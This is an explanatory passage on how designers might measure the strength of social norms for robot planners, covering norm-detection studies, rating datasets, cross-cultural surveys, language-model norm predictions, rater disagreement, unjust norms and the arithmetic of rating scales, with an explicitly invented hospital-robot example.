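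Low consensus in this task might only mean that people forgot to type a norm. In the norm-detection study, Malle and colleagues therefore showed 100 people four scenes and 14 actions for each. Seven of the actions were "local", meaning that people had often typed them for that scene, and seven came from other scenes. One group pressed a key to say whether each action was prescribed in the scene, and another group did the same for prohibitions. Participants accepted 92% to 93% of the local prescriptions and about half of the nonlocal ones. They accepted 70% to 82% of the prohibitions, whether local or not. Accepting a local prescription took about 1.1 seconds, while all other responses took roughly 1.3 to 1.5 seconds.

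A larger version used all eight scenes, recruited 360 people and kept 322.

| Norm type | "Yes" to local | "Yes" to nonlocal | Time for local "yes" | Time for nonlocal "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permission | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

The acceptance rates for local norms are slightly inflated because the researchers dropped 17 people who had accepted five or fewer of the 28 local items, but that wouldn't explain the difference in speed. The researchers explain that difference by proposing that seeing a place immediately activates its prescriptions, whereas people retrieve a prohibition only when something makes them think of the action. Other beaches need a rule against nudity because some beaches allow it, but people don't need to be reminded that murder is prohibited on every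 beach.

They also concluded that people have difficulty telling which prohibitions belong to a scene. They based this on a signal-detection analysis, which measures how well people distinguish local from nonlocal norms, separately from their general readiness to say yes. Sensitivity was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. But the analysis counts every "yes" to a nonlocal prohibition as a mistake, and many of those answers may be correct. For example, a smoking ban that people typed for one scene could easily apply in another.

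### The norms a survey will miss

People asked an open question such as "What are you not allowed to do here?" will therefore leave out many prohibitions, and will probably leave out the most obvious ones most often. These omissions do no harm among people, but a robot treats an action with no entry as irrelevant, so a norm that everybody takes for granted would have no effect on its plans.

For the same reason, designers shouldn't use the number of people who mention a norm as a measure of its strength. Participants tended to type more widely shared norms earlier, but the correlation was weak (−.26) and involves agreement rather than strength. Malle and colleagues list the relation between strength, consensus and speed as a question for future research.

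The detection task suggests a remedy. Because a robot has a limited repertoire, designers can ask people about each of its actions in each context. With 12 contexts and 50 actions, there are 600 combinations. If 20 people rate each one and a rating takes ten seconds, the ratings take about 33 hours in total, which is manageable. But contexts have variants. A patient's room differs according to whether a doctor is present, a visitor is present, the patient is asleep, the patient has asked a question, or the robot is bringing medication. Five such yes-or-no features turn each context into 32 and increase the total rating time to more than 1,000 hours.

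Designers could write the norms themselves instead, but their guesses need checking. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, wrote 120 short scenes in which a person makes an ambiguous request, such as "hand me the spatula", and a norm, such as "cook with clean tools", should settle which object the person means. They then asked 210 people which object was meant, and kept only the 51 scenes in which the norm's object received the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those, the share of responses that chose this object alone ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm. This shows that a norm that seems obvious to researchers may not determine what other people expect of a robot. It doesn't show that the norms were wrong, because people may accept a norm and still read a request differently.

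Participants in the picture studies imagined themselves as farm workers or library visitors. Survey questions used to set a robot's norm weights should instead be about a robot in the role, since people may want a robot to announce itself where they would let a nurse walk in quietly.

### Four ways to ask about strength

Once the norms are on a list, people can choose a deontic word for each one. Malle and colleagues suggest including the words in the collection task, by asking which actions are "required" in a context and which are only "suggested". This gives each norm a grade in familiar language. But the results of Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that a word can also reflect where a norm comes from, so a nurse might call something "forbidden" mainly because the manual forbids it. It is also unclear whether people reserve the strong words for strong norms when they make lists. In the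 replication of the picture study, asking what people "should" do, were "obligated" to do and were "required" to do produced the same pattern.

A number from −1 (forbidden) to +1 (obligatory) records both the kind of norm and its strength, but a 0 is ambiguous. Someone who answers 0 may think that the action is permitted, or that no norm applies to it. An average of 0 can also hide disagreement. If half the staff say the robot must wake a sleeping patient for medication (+0.8) and the other half say it must not (−0.8), the average is 0, as if nobody cared. It is safer to ask first whether people want the action done, want it avoided or don't mind, and then how strongly.

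Many robotics studies ask how *appropriate* an action is. A very low rating usually indicates a prohibition, but a very high one doesn't indicate a prescription. Patients might rate "announce yourself" and "tell a cheerful joke" as equally appropriate, but complain only if the robot left out the announcement. The strength of a prescription depends on how much people object when the action is left out, so researchers could also ask how inappropriate it would be for the robot to leave it out.

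Questions about social pressure best match the definition of norm strength as a demand that people make of each other. Their weakness is that people report only the pressure they notice, so a very strong norm could get a modest rating. For example, hardly anyone feels pressure not to poison a patient, because hardly anyone considers doing it. People can also feel strong pressure to do something they regard as morally neutral.

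These differences matter more for a planner than for most moral psychology. O'Hara and colleagues found small wording effects for taboo and disgusting acts, which changed how strong or certain the judgments were but didn't move them across the midpoint between acceptable and unacceptable. Such effects are tolerable for a researcher who wants to know whether people condemn an act, but a norm weight depends on the strength of the judgment.

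### What existing datasets measure

Three large collections already contain ratings of specific actions, but their raters answered different questions from the ones a designer would ask to set norm weights.

MANNERS-DB is the dataset closest to robotics. To build it, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022), in *Mind Your Manners!*, generated 1,000 scenes of a simulated living room with a robot, varying features such as the number and positions of people, the presence of children or animals, and whether music was playing. They considered 16 robot actions, including vacuuming, carrying warm food and starting a conversation, and collected 15 people's ratings per scene from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) gives the dataset's size as 750 scenes and 11,050 annotations.

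The ratings depend on the scene in sensible ways. In the preprint, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) reported that people found vacuuming or carrying big objects inappropriate when the robot was very close to someone, but starting a conversation more appropriate at close range. They also trained a neural network to predict the ratings from 29 features of a scene. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.48 points on the five-point scale. Prediction of this kind is one way to handle the very large number of context variants, because people need to rate only a sample of them.

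Later versions cover more robots and places. Doğan and colleagues describe MannersDB+, which covers nine actions and three robots, with 1,000 scenes per robot and 9,238 annotators in total. *Mind the Context* (2026) combines home scenes with five kinds of office space, such as a hallway and a meeting room, and averages all the ratings of an action in a scene into one score. *StARS* (2026) instead uses MannersDB+ to model what individual people find appropriate.

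All of these ratings measure approval, with the limits described above. A score of 5 for carrying drinks doesn't mean that anyone demands that the robot do it. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because people may object for reasons other than a norm. When Doğan and colleagues sorted annotators' written explanations, the categories included whether people were busy, whether the action was safe, and whether the robot was capable of it. People may rate a small robot carrying a table as inappropriate only because they expect it to drop the table.

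*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presents a much larger dataset, built from 104,000 situations in two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers answered several questions about the action in each rule, including "How much cultural pressure do you (or those you know) feel" about it. They also recorded the moral judgment expressed in the rule, whether or not they shared it. Both questions had five possible answers, illustrated with examples.

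| Cultural pressure | Example | Social judgment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure against | Harming an animal on purpose | Very bad | Slashing tyres |
| Pressure against | Buying jewellery you can't afford | Bad | Littering |
| Discretionary | Reading before bed | Expected / OK | Wearing clothes |
| Pressure for | Being honest | Good | Driving a friend to the airport |
| Strong pressure for | Wearing clothes in public | Very good | Buying groceries for a neighbour short of money |

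People rate wearing clothes at the top of the pressure scale but only in the middle of the judgment scale. A planner weighted by the judgments would treat getting dressed as optional and buying the neighbour's groceries as one of its strictest duties. The pressure ratings are the better measure of norm strength, because the judgments measure how good or bad an action is, and people often praise an action most when nobody could have demanded it.

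Forbes and colleagues' dataset has only 365,000 sets of answers for 292,000 rules, so most rules have a single worker's opinion and no measure of agreement between workers. Instead, workers guessed how many people would agree with each judgment. For one plot, Forbes and colleagues multiplied the judgment (−2 to 2) by this guess (0 to 4), while warning that ordinal values don't really permit it. Another reason for designers not to copy this method is that the product combines severity with agreement, which a robot needs as separate values. An action that half of people consider "very bad" scores −4 (−2 × 2), the same as one that nearly everyone considers "bad" (−1 × 4). There were also only 137 workers, mostly white and living in the United States, and Abrams and colleagues note that the rules lack the physical detail of tasks like tidying and serving.

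*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) captures context better by asking workers in which circumstances a given behaviour in a given setting would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". The resulting 155,000 norms show how small changes in context can reverse a judgment. A waiter may drink soda, and people may drink soda while working, but a waiter who is serving customers may not. A designer therefore can't infer a norm's strength in a combined context from its strength in each part.

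NormBank's three labels don't measure deontic strength. Ziems and colleagues define "expected" as "required by duty or anticipated with high probability", so a nurse washing her hands and a visitor looking at his phone could both qualify, though only the nurse has a duty. The labels mix how strongly people demand a behaviour with how common it is, and Ziems and colleagues state that their norms describe behaviour and should not be used as advice. Independent evaluators also judged only 55% of the human-written situations they checked to be correctly labelled, partly because people from different backgrounds know different customs. NormBank could help a designer find features of a context that need separate questions, but the weights would have to come from another source.

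### A nurse-assistant robot with five norms

Suppose a hospital ward is getting a robot to bring patients their medication. Some of the norm names here follow examples from Malle and colleagues, but the survey and its numbers are invented.

The designers define the community as the ward's staff and patients. They start with one context, in which the robot is delivering medication to a patient's room while a visitor is there. They show 40 people a picture of the room, with the sentence "You are a robot delivering medication here", and ask half of them what the robot is supposed to do and the other half what it is not allowed to do. People often mention being quiet, announcing itself and answering the patient's questions. Two people say that the robot must not discuss the patient's condition in front of the visitor. Nobody says that the robot must not hand over medication without checking the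 patient's wristband, a prohibition the designers find in the hospital manual.

A second group of 40 then sees all five norms. They say whether each norm applies and, if it does, rate from 1 to 11 how strongly the ward wants the robot to do or not do the action. They also choose one of Malle's words.

| Norm | Kind | Typed by (of 20) | Applies (of 40) | Mean strength | Most common word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
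| Be quiet | Prescription | 14 | 38 | 6.2 | encouraged |
| Announce yourself | Prescription | 9 | 36 | 8.6 | expected |
| Answer the patient's questions | Prescription | 7 | 37 | 8.9 | expected |
| Discuss the patient's condition in front of the visitor | Prohibition | 2 | 35 | 9.6 | barred |
| Hand over medication without checking the wristband | Prohibition | 0 | 39 | 10.7 | forbidden |

In this example, the norms that people typed least often are the strongest. If the designers had kept only norms that at least five people typed, they would have lost both prohibitions. If they had used the counts as weights, the robot would have given more weight to keeping the room quiet than to protecting the patient's medication.

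In the table, answering the patient's question is rated 8.9 and being quiet 6.2. These ratings aren't directly comparable, because people rated "be quiet" without imagining that the patient had just spoken to the robot. When the designers describe that situation and ask again, the rating for being quiet drops to 2.1, so most of the conflict came from using the first rating outside its context. The visitor's presence can still create a real conflict if the patient asks about a diagnosis, and the designers would have to ask about that situation separately.

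## Deciding whose ratings to use and where they hold

In the invented hospital survey, 36 people agreed that the robot should announce itself and gave this norm a mean strength of 8.6. Some of them will have answered 11 and others 6. Before the designers turn the mean into a norm weight, they need to know why the answers differ, because asking more people helps with only some kinds of variation.

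### Why people rate the same norm differently

We can treat each answer as a sum:

rating = norm's strength in this context + rater's general leaning + rater's own view of this norm + noise

Each part leaves its own pattern in the data.

| What varies | How it shows in the data | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise within a rater | The same person answers the same question differently on another day, in no particular direction | More raters, or repeated questions |
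| Use of the scale | A person's answers run high, low or to the extremes on every topic | Correcting each person's answers |
| Real disagreement | People differ about particular norms, and still differ the second time round | Deciding whose view should count |
| Context | Most people's answers move the same way when the scene changes | A separate rating for each scene |

A survey that asks each question only once can't separate noise from real disagreement, since both spread out the ratings. The designers could ask some of the raters the same questions again two weeks later. Suppose the ratings for announcing have a variance of 4, and the change in a person's answer between the two surveys has a variance of 3. Both answers contribute noise to that change, so the noise in a single answer has half the variance, or 1.5. The remaining 2.5 comes from lasting differences between people. Adding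 raters would make the mean more precise but wouldn't reduce those differences.

Careless answers add to the noise, and they can be common. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies for *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, and only 15,599 passed the attention checks. The pass rate varied widely between societies. The main results were similar without the people who failed, but far fewer careless answers could distort the results of a ward survey with 40 raters.

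People also use scales differently. Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, noted that people in some nations are more inclined to give extreme answers or to agree with any survey statement. They adjusted each answer for that person's mean across the whole survey, which included questions about personality, and the results hardly changed. This correction would be riskier in a survey that asked only about norms. A nurse who wants the robot to be strict about everything would have a high mean, and removing it would make her look no stricter than a colleague who wants the robot to be relaxed about everything. Adding a few questions on unrelated topics would help show whether she tends to give high ratings whatever the subject.

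Real disagreement is the hardest to handle because an average can hide it, as with the staff who were split over waking a patient for medication. This can happen even when the two sides are uneven. For example, 20 patients might rate whether the robot should call them by their first names, on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). If twelve are in favour and answer +0.4, while eight object strongly and answer −0.9, the mean is (12 × 0.4 − 8 × 0.9) / 20 = −0.12. That is a very mild objection, which none of the 20 patients holds.

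### Whether a word keeps its strength

If raters answer with deontic words instead of numbers, the designers also have to assume that each word means the same thing every time. Malle didn't know whether the words keep their strength from one moral domain to another, and he wondered whether people distinguish more grades of harm than of offences against loyalty or sanctity. The domain may matter, since O'Hara and colleagues found that people distinguished "forbidden" from "inappropriate" for disgusting eating habits but not for harm.

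To test this directly, designers could pair several words with several acts and ask people how strong each resulting norm is. People might rate both "objectionable" and "unacceptable" for lying, then again for jumping a queue. If the gap between the words were the same for every act, a fixed order of words would be safe to use. If the gap changed or reversed, the designers would need a rating for each combination and might as well ask for numbers instead of words. The ward survey already allows a rough check because it collects both a word and a number for each norm. If "unacceptable" was paired with ratings around 7 for noise and around 9.5 for breaches of privacy, the word alone would be a poor source of weights.

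Malle also didn't know how consistently each person uses the words over time. He argued that people who used them erratically couldn't agree with each other as closely as his participants did, so each person's consistency should be at least as high as the agreement between people. The argument is sound, but it only sets a minimum. In the study with the lowest agreement on prescriptions (ICC = .35), noise could in principle account for most of the variation. Malle acknowledged that the argument also covers only a single sitting. If everyone gradually began to use "unacceptable" for milder offences, the word would become weaker, but people would still agree just as closely.

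### Differences between countries

Gelfand and colleagues compared "tight" cultures, which have strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, with "loose" ones. Between 2000 and 2003, they surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, about half of them students. Participants rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, such as arguing, singing and eating, would be in each of 15 situations, such as a library, a bus and a party. A nation's average across these 180 ratings measures how much its everyday situations constrain people. Participants also answered six general questions about how strict their country's norms are. The resulting tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, and the United States scored 5.1.

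Gelfand and colleagues found that nations with higher tightness scores also had more constraining situations (r = 0.55). They accidentally swap "tight" and "loose" in their next sentence, but the correlation and the rest of the paper make the direction clear.

Differences between nations accounted for 31% of the variance in people's constraint scores, so most of the variation was among people in the same nation. Even so, the national means had a reliability of 0.99. Both figures can be right, because the reliability of a group's mean rises with the number of raters, n:

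reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Here the ICC, the share of variance between groups, is 0.31. With 200 raters per nation the formula gives a reliability of 0.99, and with only ten it still gives 0.82. Two wards in one hospital probably differ much less than two nations. If only 5% of the variance were between wards, 40 raters per ward would give a reliability of 0.68. The designers would then do better to pool the wards, or at least to move each ward's mean towards the overall mean. Even a reliable national mean would be a poor guide to what one particular patient wants.

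The 90-society survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, took place in 2023 and 2024. People rated 150 combinations of 15 behaviours and ten situations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). Most societies ranked the combinations in a similar order, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. A designer who moves a robot to another country can therefore expect most of its prohibitions to carry over, though the new community may hold them more or less strictly.

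Some of the differences in strictness between societies were associated with what the researchers call individualistic morality, which means giving care, fairness and liberty priority over loyalty, authority and purity. Societies ranged from −1.9 (Ethiopia) to 1.3 (Sweden) on this measure, and ratings were 0.28 points more permissive for each point higher. That predicts a difference of about 0.9 points between Ethiopia and Sweden, on a rating scale that spans five points.

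A single adjustment for each country would not quite be enough. Even after accounting for their greater overall permissiveness, more individualistic societies were more tolerant of vulgar behaviour but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. These effects were small, with standardised coefficients of 0.02 to 0.06.

The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would object to. How often people chose "vulgar" depended mostly on the behaviour. The situation accounted for only 9% of the variance, compared with 60% for "inconsiderate" and 79% for "lacks sense". So a robot could probably keep the same weight against swearing in every room of a hospital, but its designers would have to collect ratings of noise for each room.

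These surveys measured approval, which isn't the same as how strongly people demand that others comply. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) links the two. In the study, 22,863 people rated how appropriate the behaviour was in ten scenarios, such as someone listening to music on headphones at a funeral, and how appropriate various responses would be. The less appropriate people found the behaviour, the more they approved of an angry remark (an average correlation of −0.77 within countries), gossip (−0.67) and avoiding the person in future (−0.39). Low approval therefore seems to reflect a demand, at least for prohibitions.

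But countries differed over how people should respond to a norm violation. People in countries with higher median incomes approved less of physical confrontation (r = −0.67) and more of gossip (r = 0.58). Some of that contrast may come from the analysis, because Eriksson and colleagues standardised each person's ratings, so higher ratings for one response had to come with lower ratings for others. Still, a designer who measured norm strength by asking whether people would confront a violator would probably underestimate it in a community that prefers to gossip. Norm strength would be even harder for a robot to learn from people's reactions, because in 31 of the 57 countries people considered doing nothing the most appropriate response.

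### Changes over time

The Global Study repeated 12 behaviours and ten situations from the earlier survey, which allowed Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues to compare 22 societies across about 20 years. Overall, ratings became only 0.03 points more permissive. The averages for particular behaviours moved more:

| Behaviour | Average change (six-point scale) | Societies that became more permissive |
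|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Gelfand and colleagues had already found similar stability in the United States. They measured how constraining each situation is, and their results correlated at 0.92 with a measure from 1974.

At this pace, designers could repeat a survey every few years and miss little. But two surveys 20 years apart can't show whether a change was gradual or sudden, and some norms change suddenly. In early 2020, people in many countries stopped shaking hands within weeks because of COVID-19. A greeting robot with a five-year-old norm base would have kept offering its hand, so such a robot also needs a way for users to correct its norms between surveys.

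### What language models can predict

International surveys are expensive, and even the small nurse-robot survey could take more than 1,000 hours if it covered every variant of every room. A language model could fill in the ratings in minutes. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate those ratings would be. 555 Americans had rated combinations of 37 behaviours and 15 situations from 0 to 9, and the researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for each combination.

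OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating with a mean error of 0.68 points, which was closer than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points and beat at least 98% of the participants. However, the participants were giving their own views, not predicting the average, so anyone who sincerely disagreed with the majority counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take to be a shared standard.

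Some of the errors were large. People rated reading in church at 6.43, presumably with hymns and prayers in mind, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. The models also tended to err in the same direction (their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60), so averaging several models would remove only part of the error. GPT-5's estimates explained 91% of the variance in the human averages, against 89% for GPT-4.5, but were further off in absolute terms, so a model may order norms very well and still give a planner the wrong numbers.

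Newer models have replaced all four and may be more accurate, but accuracy for Americans doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reached its conclusion by comparing model estimates with the data from the 90 societies. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found a similar problem using two international opinion surveys. The models it tested rated most topics as more acceptable than people did, and their scores varied less than the survey data, especially on sexuality and the family.

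A model's estimate of the average view may also be politically biased within a single country. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave more weight to the moral concerns that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise, than a representative sample of US adults did. The gap was larger in more capable models. The study compared the models with only one human sample and describes its results as preliminary.

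Models' ratings can also miss the effect of small changes in context. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed that models' moral ratings matched people's on 30 existing scenarios, then changed a few words in them. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. This kind of error is worrying for robots because a norm's strength can depend on a detail such as whether the patient is asleep.

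Even a perfect prediction of the average would leave out how much people disagree, as with the patients and their first names. It would also leave out their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts and reasons with those of human annotators on 500 moral questions. The models often reached the same verdict as most of the annotators but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. Reasons matter when the scene changes. If people want quiet because a patient is sleeping, they'll stop demanding it when she wakes up, but if they want it out of respect for the doctor, they'll demand it until the doctor leaves.

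Models seem most useful for drafting the ratings and choosing what to ask. People could then rate a random sample of norms to measure the models' errors, and also rate every norm that involves safety or that groups are likely to see differently.

### What to do when raters disagree

The hospital could give each community its own weights. If the eight patients who dislike first names were all over 70 and the other twelve were all younger, one weight for each age group would suit everyone. Real groups are rarely so uniform, and a robot that guessed people's wishes from their age or nationality would often offend them. Separate weights make more sense for communities with a clear boundary, such as a ward or a religious care home, if enough people rate each norm.

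Using the median instead of the mean would reduce the influence of careless or extreme answers, and it requires only that the ratings can be ranked. For the 20 patients the median is +0.4, so the robot would use first names despite eight strong objections. The median can also change sharply when a few people change their answers. If three of the other twelve patients switched to −0.9, the median would fall from +0.4 to −0.9, while the mean would fall only from −0.12 to about −0.32.

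A third option is to keep the whole distribution of answers. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) argues for this in a related field, the evaluation of models that identify moral values in text. It criticises an earlier comparison for accepting only majority verdicts as correct, which left out the more ambiguous cases. It instead models the annotators' disagreement statistically.

Keeping the distribution doesn't necessarily change what a robot does. Suppose the penalty for going against a patient's wish equals the strength of the wish, and that we can add these penalties up. Using first names then has an expected penalty of 8/20 × 0.9 = 0.36, and avoiding them has one of 12/20 × 0.4 = 0.24. The robot should avoid them, which the mean of −0.12 also implies, because the mean is the second penalty minus the first.

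The distribution becomes useful once the robot can ask. If asking "What would you like me to call you?" carries an annoyance penalty of 0.05, and the robot then does what the patient wants, asking is clearly better than either guess. But if all 20 patients had answered −0.12, the robot could avoid first names without going against anyone's preference, and asking would only annoy them. The mean is the same in both cases, so a robot that stored only the mean couldn't tell when to ask. Designers could also use the distribution to rule out anything that a sizeable minority strongly rejects.

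Asking someone works best when the answer affects only them. One patient can't decide the television volume in a shared lounge, and a patient in a hurry shouldn't be able to waive the hospital's rule about checking wristbands. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask.

### When the community's norm is unjust

Even a perfect survey shows only what a community demands, and communities sometimes demand things that are wrong. A survey of white residents in a segregated American town would have found strong norms in favour of segregation, and a robot with weights from that survey would have helped enforce them. Surveying more residents would have made the estimate more precise, but the norms would have been just as wrong. Critics of norm-following robots raise this as a general objection to treating a community's norms as a guide to good behaviour.

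A survey can also miss the people a norm affects most, so high agreement among raters is no evidence that the norm is fair to people outside the sample. Suppose a hospital's reception robot asks visitors to uncover their faces because staff rate this as "expected". If none of the raters wears a face veil, they may agree almost perfectly, and the robot will still turn away or humiliate some Muslim women.

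People may even report a norm that most of them dislike, because each wrongly believes the others support it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found in the 1970s that white Americans overestimated other white people's support for strict segregation. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller later found that many college students disliked heavy drinking but thought other students approved of it.

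Malle's survey question is vulnerable to this because it asks how strongly the *community* wants something, so people would answer with their mistaken belief about what others want. A robot that then followed the norm would give everyone further evidence that the norm was popular. Designers could instead ask raters both what they want themselves and what they think others want. If people's own ratings averaged 3 and their guesses about others averaged 8, the norm would probably not deserve a high weight.

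One reply to the objection is that a robot that ignored the ratings would still follow norms, namely whatever its designers considered normal. Those norms would be no safer, and outsiders would find them harder to inspect. This is a good reason to publish the ratings, but it doesn't make an unjust norm acceptable.

Malle and colleagues can also reply that their norm base is only a starting point, which users will keep correcting. Those corrections help with outdated norms and honest mistakes, but they help less when most users approve of an unjust norm. Those users will see nothing to correct, and the few who object may be visitors who never encounter the robot again.

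A stronger safeguard is to review the list of norms and remove those that violate people's rights before anyone turns the ratings into weights. Otherwise, if a planner adds up the weights of violated norms, a strongly held prejudice could outweigh several mild courtesies. People from the groups that a norm affects should take part in the review, even if they are too few to change an average rating.

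Critics may object that such a review is paternalistic because a small panel decides which norms everyone else has to live with. This objection has some merit when the panel tries to improve people, for instance by having the robot refuse requests that contain swear words. It is much weaker when the panel protects others from harm, which even liberals such as John Stuart Mill accepted as a reason to limit people's freedom.

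Ratings of a rejected norm can still be useful. If they show that many staff expect visitors to uncover their faces, the reception robot can let a veiled visitor in and explain the hospital's policy to anyone who complains.

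## Checking whether the ratings can be added and compared

Once the designers have chosen their raters and removed any unjust norms, they have an average rating for each remaining norm. A planner would multiply these ratings by probabilities, which requires the ratios between ratings to be meaningful, as in the kitchen example. It would then add the results, which assumes that the badness of breaking two norms equals the sum of their ratings. Malle's studies, however, establish little more than how the deontic words rank in strength.

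### Adding ratings without a true zero

Suppose a robot must either do one "forbidden" thing or two milder things, one "unacceptable" and one "frowned upon", and it picks the option with the lower total weight. With Malle's means on the scale from 1 to 11, the forbidden act has a weight of 10.58 and the other two add up to 7.31 + 4.25 = 11.56, so the robot does the forbidden thing. If we number the same eleven points from 0 to 10, people's judgments stay the same but every mean falls by one. The forbidden act now has a weight of 9.58 and the other two add up to 6.31 + 3.25 = 9.56, so the robot does the two milder things instead.

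That reversal relies on the mean for "frowned upon", which is probably a misprint. If the real mean is 4.51, the centre of the interval, the two milder acts have the greater total weight under either numbering. But the choice between one "barred" act and a pair of acts, one "objectionable" and one "frowned upon", still reverses when the numbering changes, whichever mean is right.

| What the robot does | Cost, numbered 1 to 11 | Cost, numbered 0 to 10 |
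|---|---|---|
| One barred act | 9.47 | 8.47 |
| The pair, with 4.25 for "frowned upon" | 10.14 | 8.14 |
| The pair, with 4.51 for "frowned upon" | 10.40 | 8.40 |

The renumbering takes one point off a single violation and two points off a pair. More generally, an interval scale lets us replace every weight w with aw + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number at all. If a plan breaks norm i with probability p_i, its cost then changes from Σ p_i w_i to

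a Σ p_i w_i + b Σ p_i

The sum Σ p_i is the plan's expected number of violations. If two plans have the same expected number, changing b doesn't affect their order, so an interval scale would be enough to choose between them. But the expected numbers usually differ, and then changing b can reverse the choice.

To fix b, we need to know which rating means that nobody minds at all. In Study 4, raters chose a number from 1 ("A little bit") to 11 ("Extremely"). If we use their ratings as they stand, we assume that an extreme demand is eleven times as strong as a slight one. If we subtract one, we assume that a slight demand weighs nothing, so the robot could ignore it any number of times without penalty. The instructions to the raters don't support either assumption.

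Even the differences between ratings may mean little. The means for "suggested" and "encouraged" are about one point apart, as are those for "encouraged" and "called for", but Malle asks whether the two differences in strength are really equal. People placing eight words on an eleven-point scale may simply spread them out. If only the order of the ratings is meaningful, we could equally well square them, and the forbidden act would then have a weight of 111.9, compared with 71.5 for the unacceptable and frowned-upon acts together.

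There is some evidence that people have a sense of how far apart moral violations are in severity, as well as how they rank. *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* reports a study in which people saw every pairing of 20 violations and chose the more severe one in each. They chose faster when the two violations were further apart in severity, a distance effect that is also typical when people compare sizes or numbers. This makes it more plausible that there is a quantity to measure, but it doesn't establish where zero is or whether an 11-point rating reproduces the distances.

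### How far individual raters overlap

The five levels on each side of Malle's scale depend on how many people took part, and his published intervals let us work out how strongly. A word in the middle of the scale, such as "called for", has an interval of about ±0.42. If the 182 people left in Study 4 after all exclusions split evenly, about 91 of them rated each side. The standard deviation of their ratings, which measures how widely individuals differ, is then

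0.42 × √91 / 1.96 ≈ 2.0

With this spread, ten raters could separate only two words in the range between "suggested" and "required". Ninety-one raters could separate about seven, and 400 raters about 13, if English had words at the right strengths.

The spread also shows how little one person's word reveals. "Called for" and "encouraged" have means one point apart, and their intervals don't overlap. But suppose we pick one rater at random for "called for" and another for "encouraged". If the ratings roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the chance that "called for" gets the higher rating is

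Φ(1.00 / 2.9) ≈ 63%

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. A coin toss would put them in the right order 50% of the time. Words at opposite ends of a side are much safer, and the same calculation gives "required" a 98% chance of beating "suggested".

A single person rating both words should do somewhat better than 63%, because a tendency to rate everything high or low affects both ratings. If such tendencies accounted for half of the variance, the figure would be about 69%. When a robot learns norms from conversation and one nurse tells it that something is "called for", it shouldn't record a strength of 7.31 ± 0.42, because ±0.42 is the uncertainty about the average of many raters. For one speaker, the uncertainty is about ±4 points, which covers most of the scale.

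### Ratings that bunch at the top

The normal curve is a poor approximation near the top of the scale, because nobody can answer more than 11. The mean for "forbidden" is 10.58, and anyone who didn't answer 11 answered 10 or less, so at least 58% of the raters must have chosen 11. Those raters had no way to rate another norm as stronger.

In the invented ward survey, the rule about checking wristbands has a mean of 10.7. A norm against injuring patients could score at most 11, which is only 3% more, although nobody thinks the two are nearly equal. Adding points to the scale, as Malle did between his second and third studies, doesn't solve this, because people can always choose the new top number for anything serious.

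Statistical models can undo some of the bunching. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* argues that average ratings can keep items in the right order but distort the distances between them. The cumulative link model that it recommends assumes that each rater has a continuous impression of an item's strength, and that the rating depends on which cut-off points the impression passes:

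P(rating ≤ k) = F(c_k − s)

Here s is the item's strength, c_k is the cut-off between ratings k and k + 1, and F describes how impressions vary around s. The model estimates the cut-offs from the data, so they don't have to be evenly spaced.

Suppose half of the raters give one norm an 11 and the rest give it a 10, while 84% give a second norm an 11 and the rest a 10. The means are 10.50 and 10.84, a difference of 0.34 points. But if F is a normal curve, the second norm is one standard deviation stronger. In the middle of the scale, where ratings have a standard deviation of about 2, the same difference in strength would separate the means by about two points.

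The choice of model can change a study's conclusion. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) used an ordinal model to reanalyse an earlier experiment, which had found no significant evidence that intent matters more for some kinds of moral offence than for others. The reanalysis found a significant effect. But the model estimates only distances, in units of the raters' own variability, so the designers would have to find the zero some other way. It also can't estimate the distance if everyone answers 11.

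### Prescriptions and prohibitions on one scale

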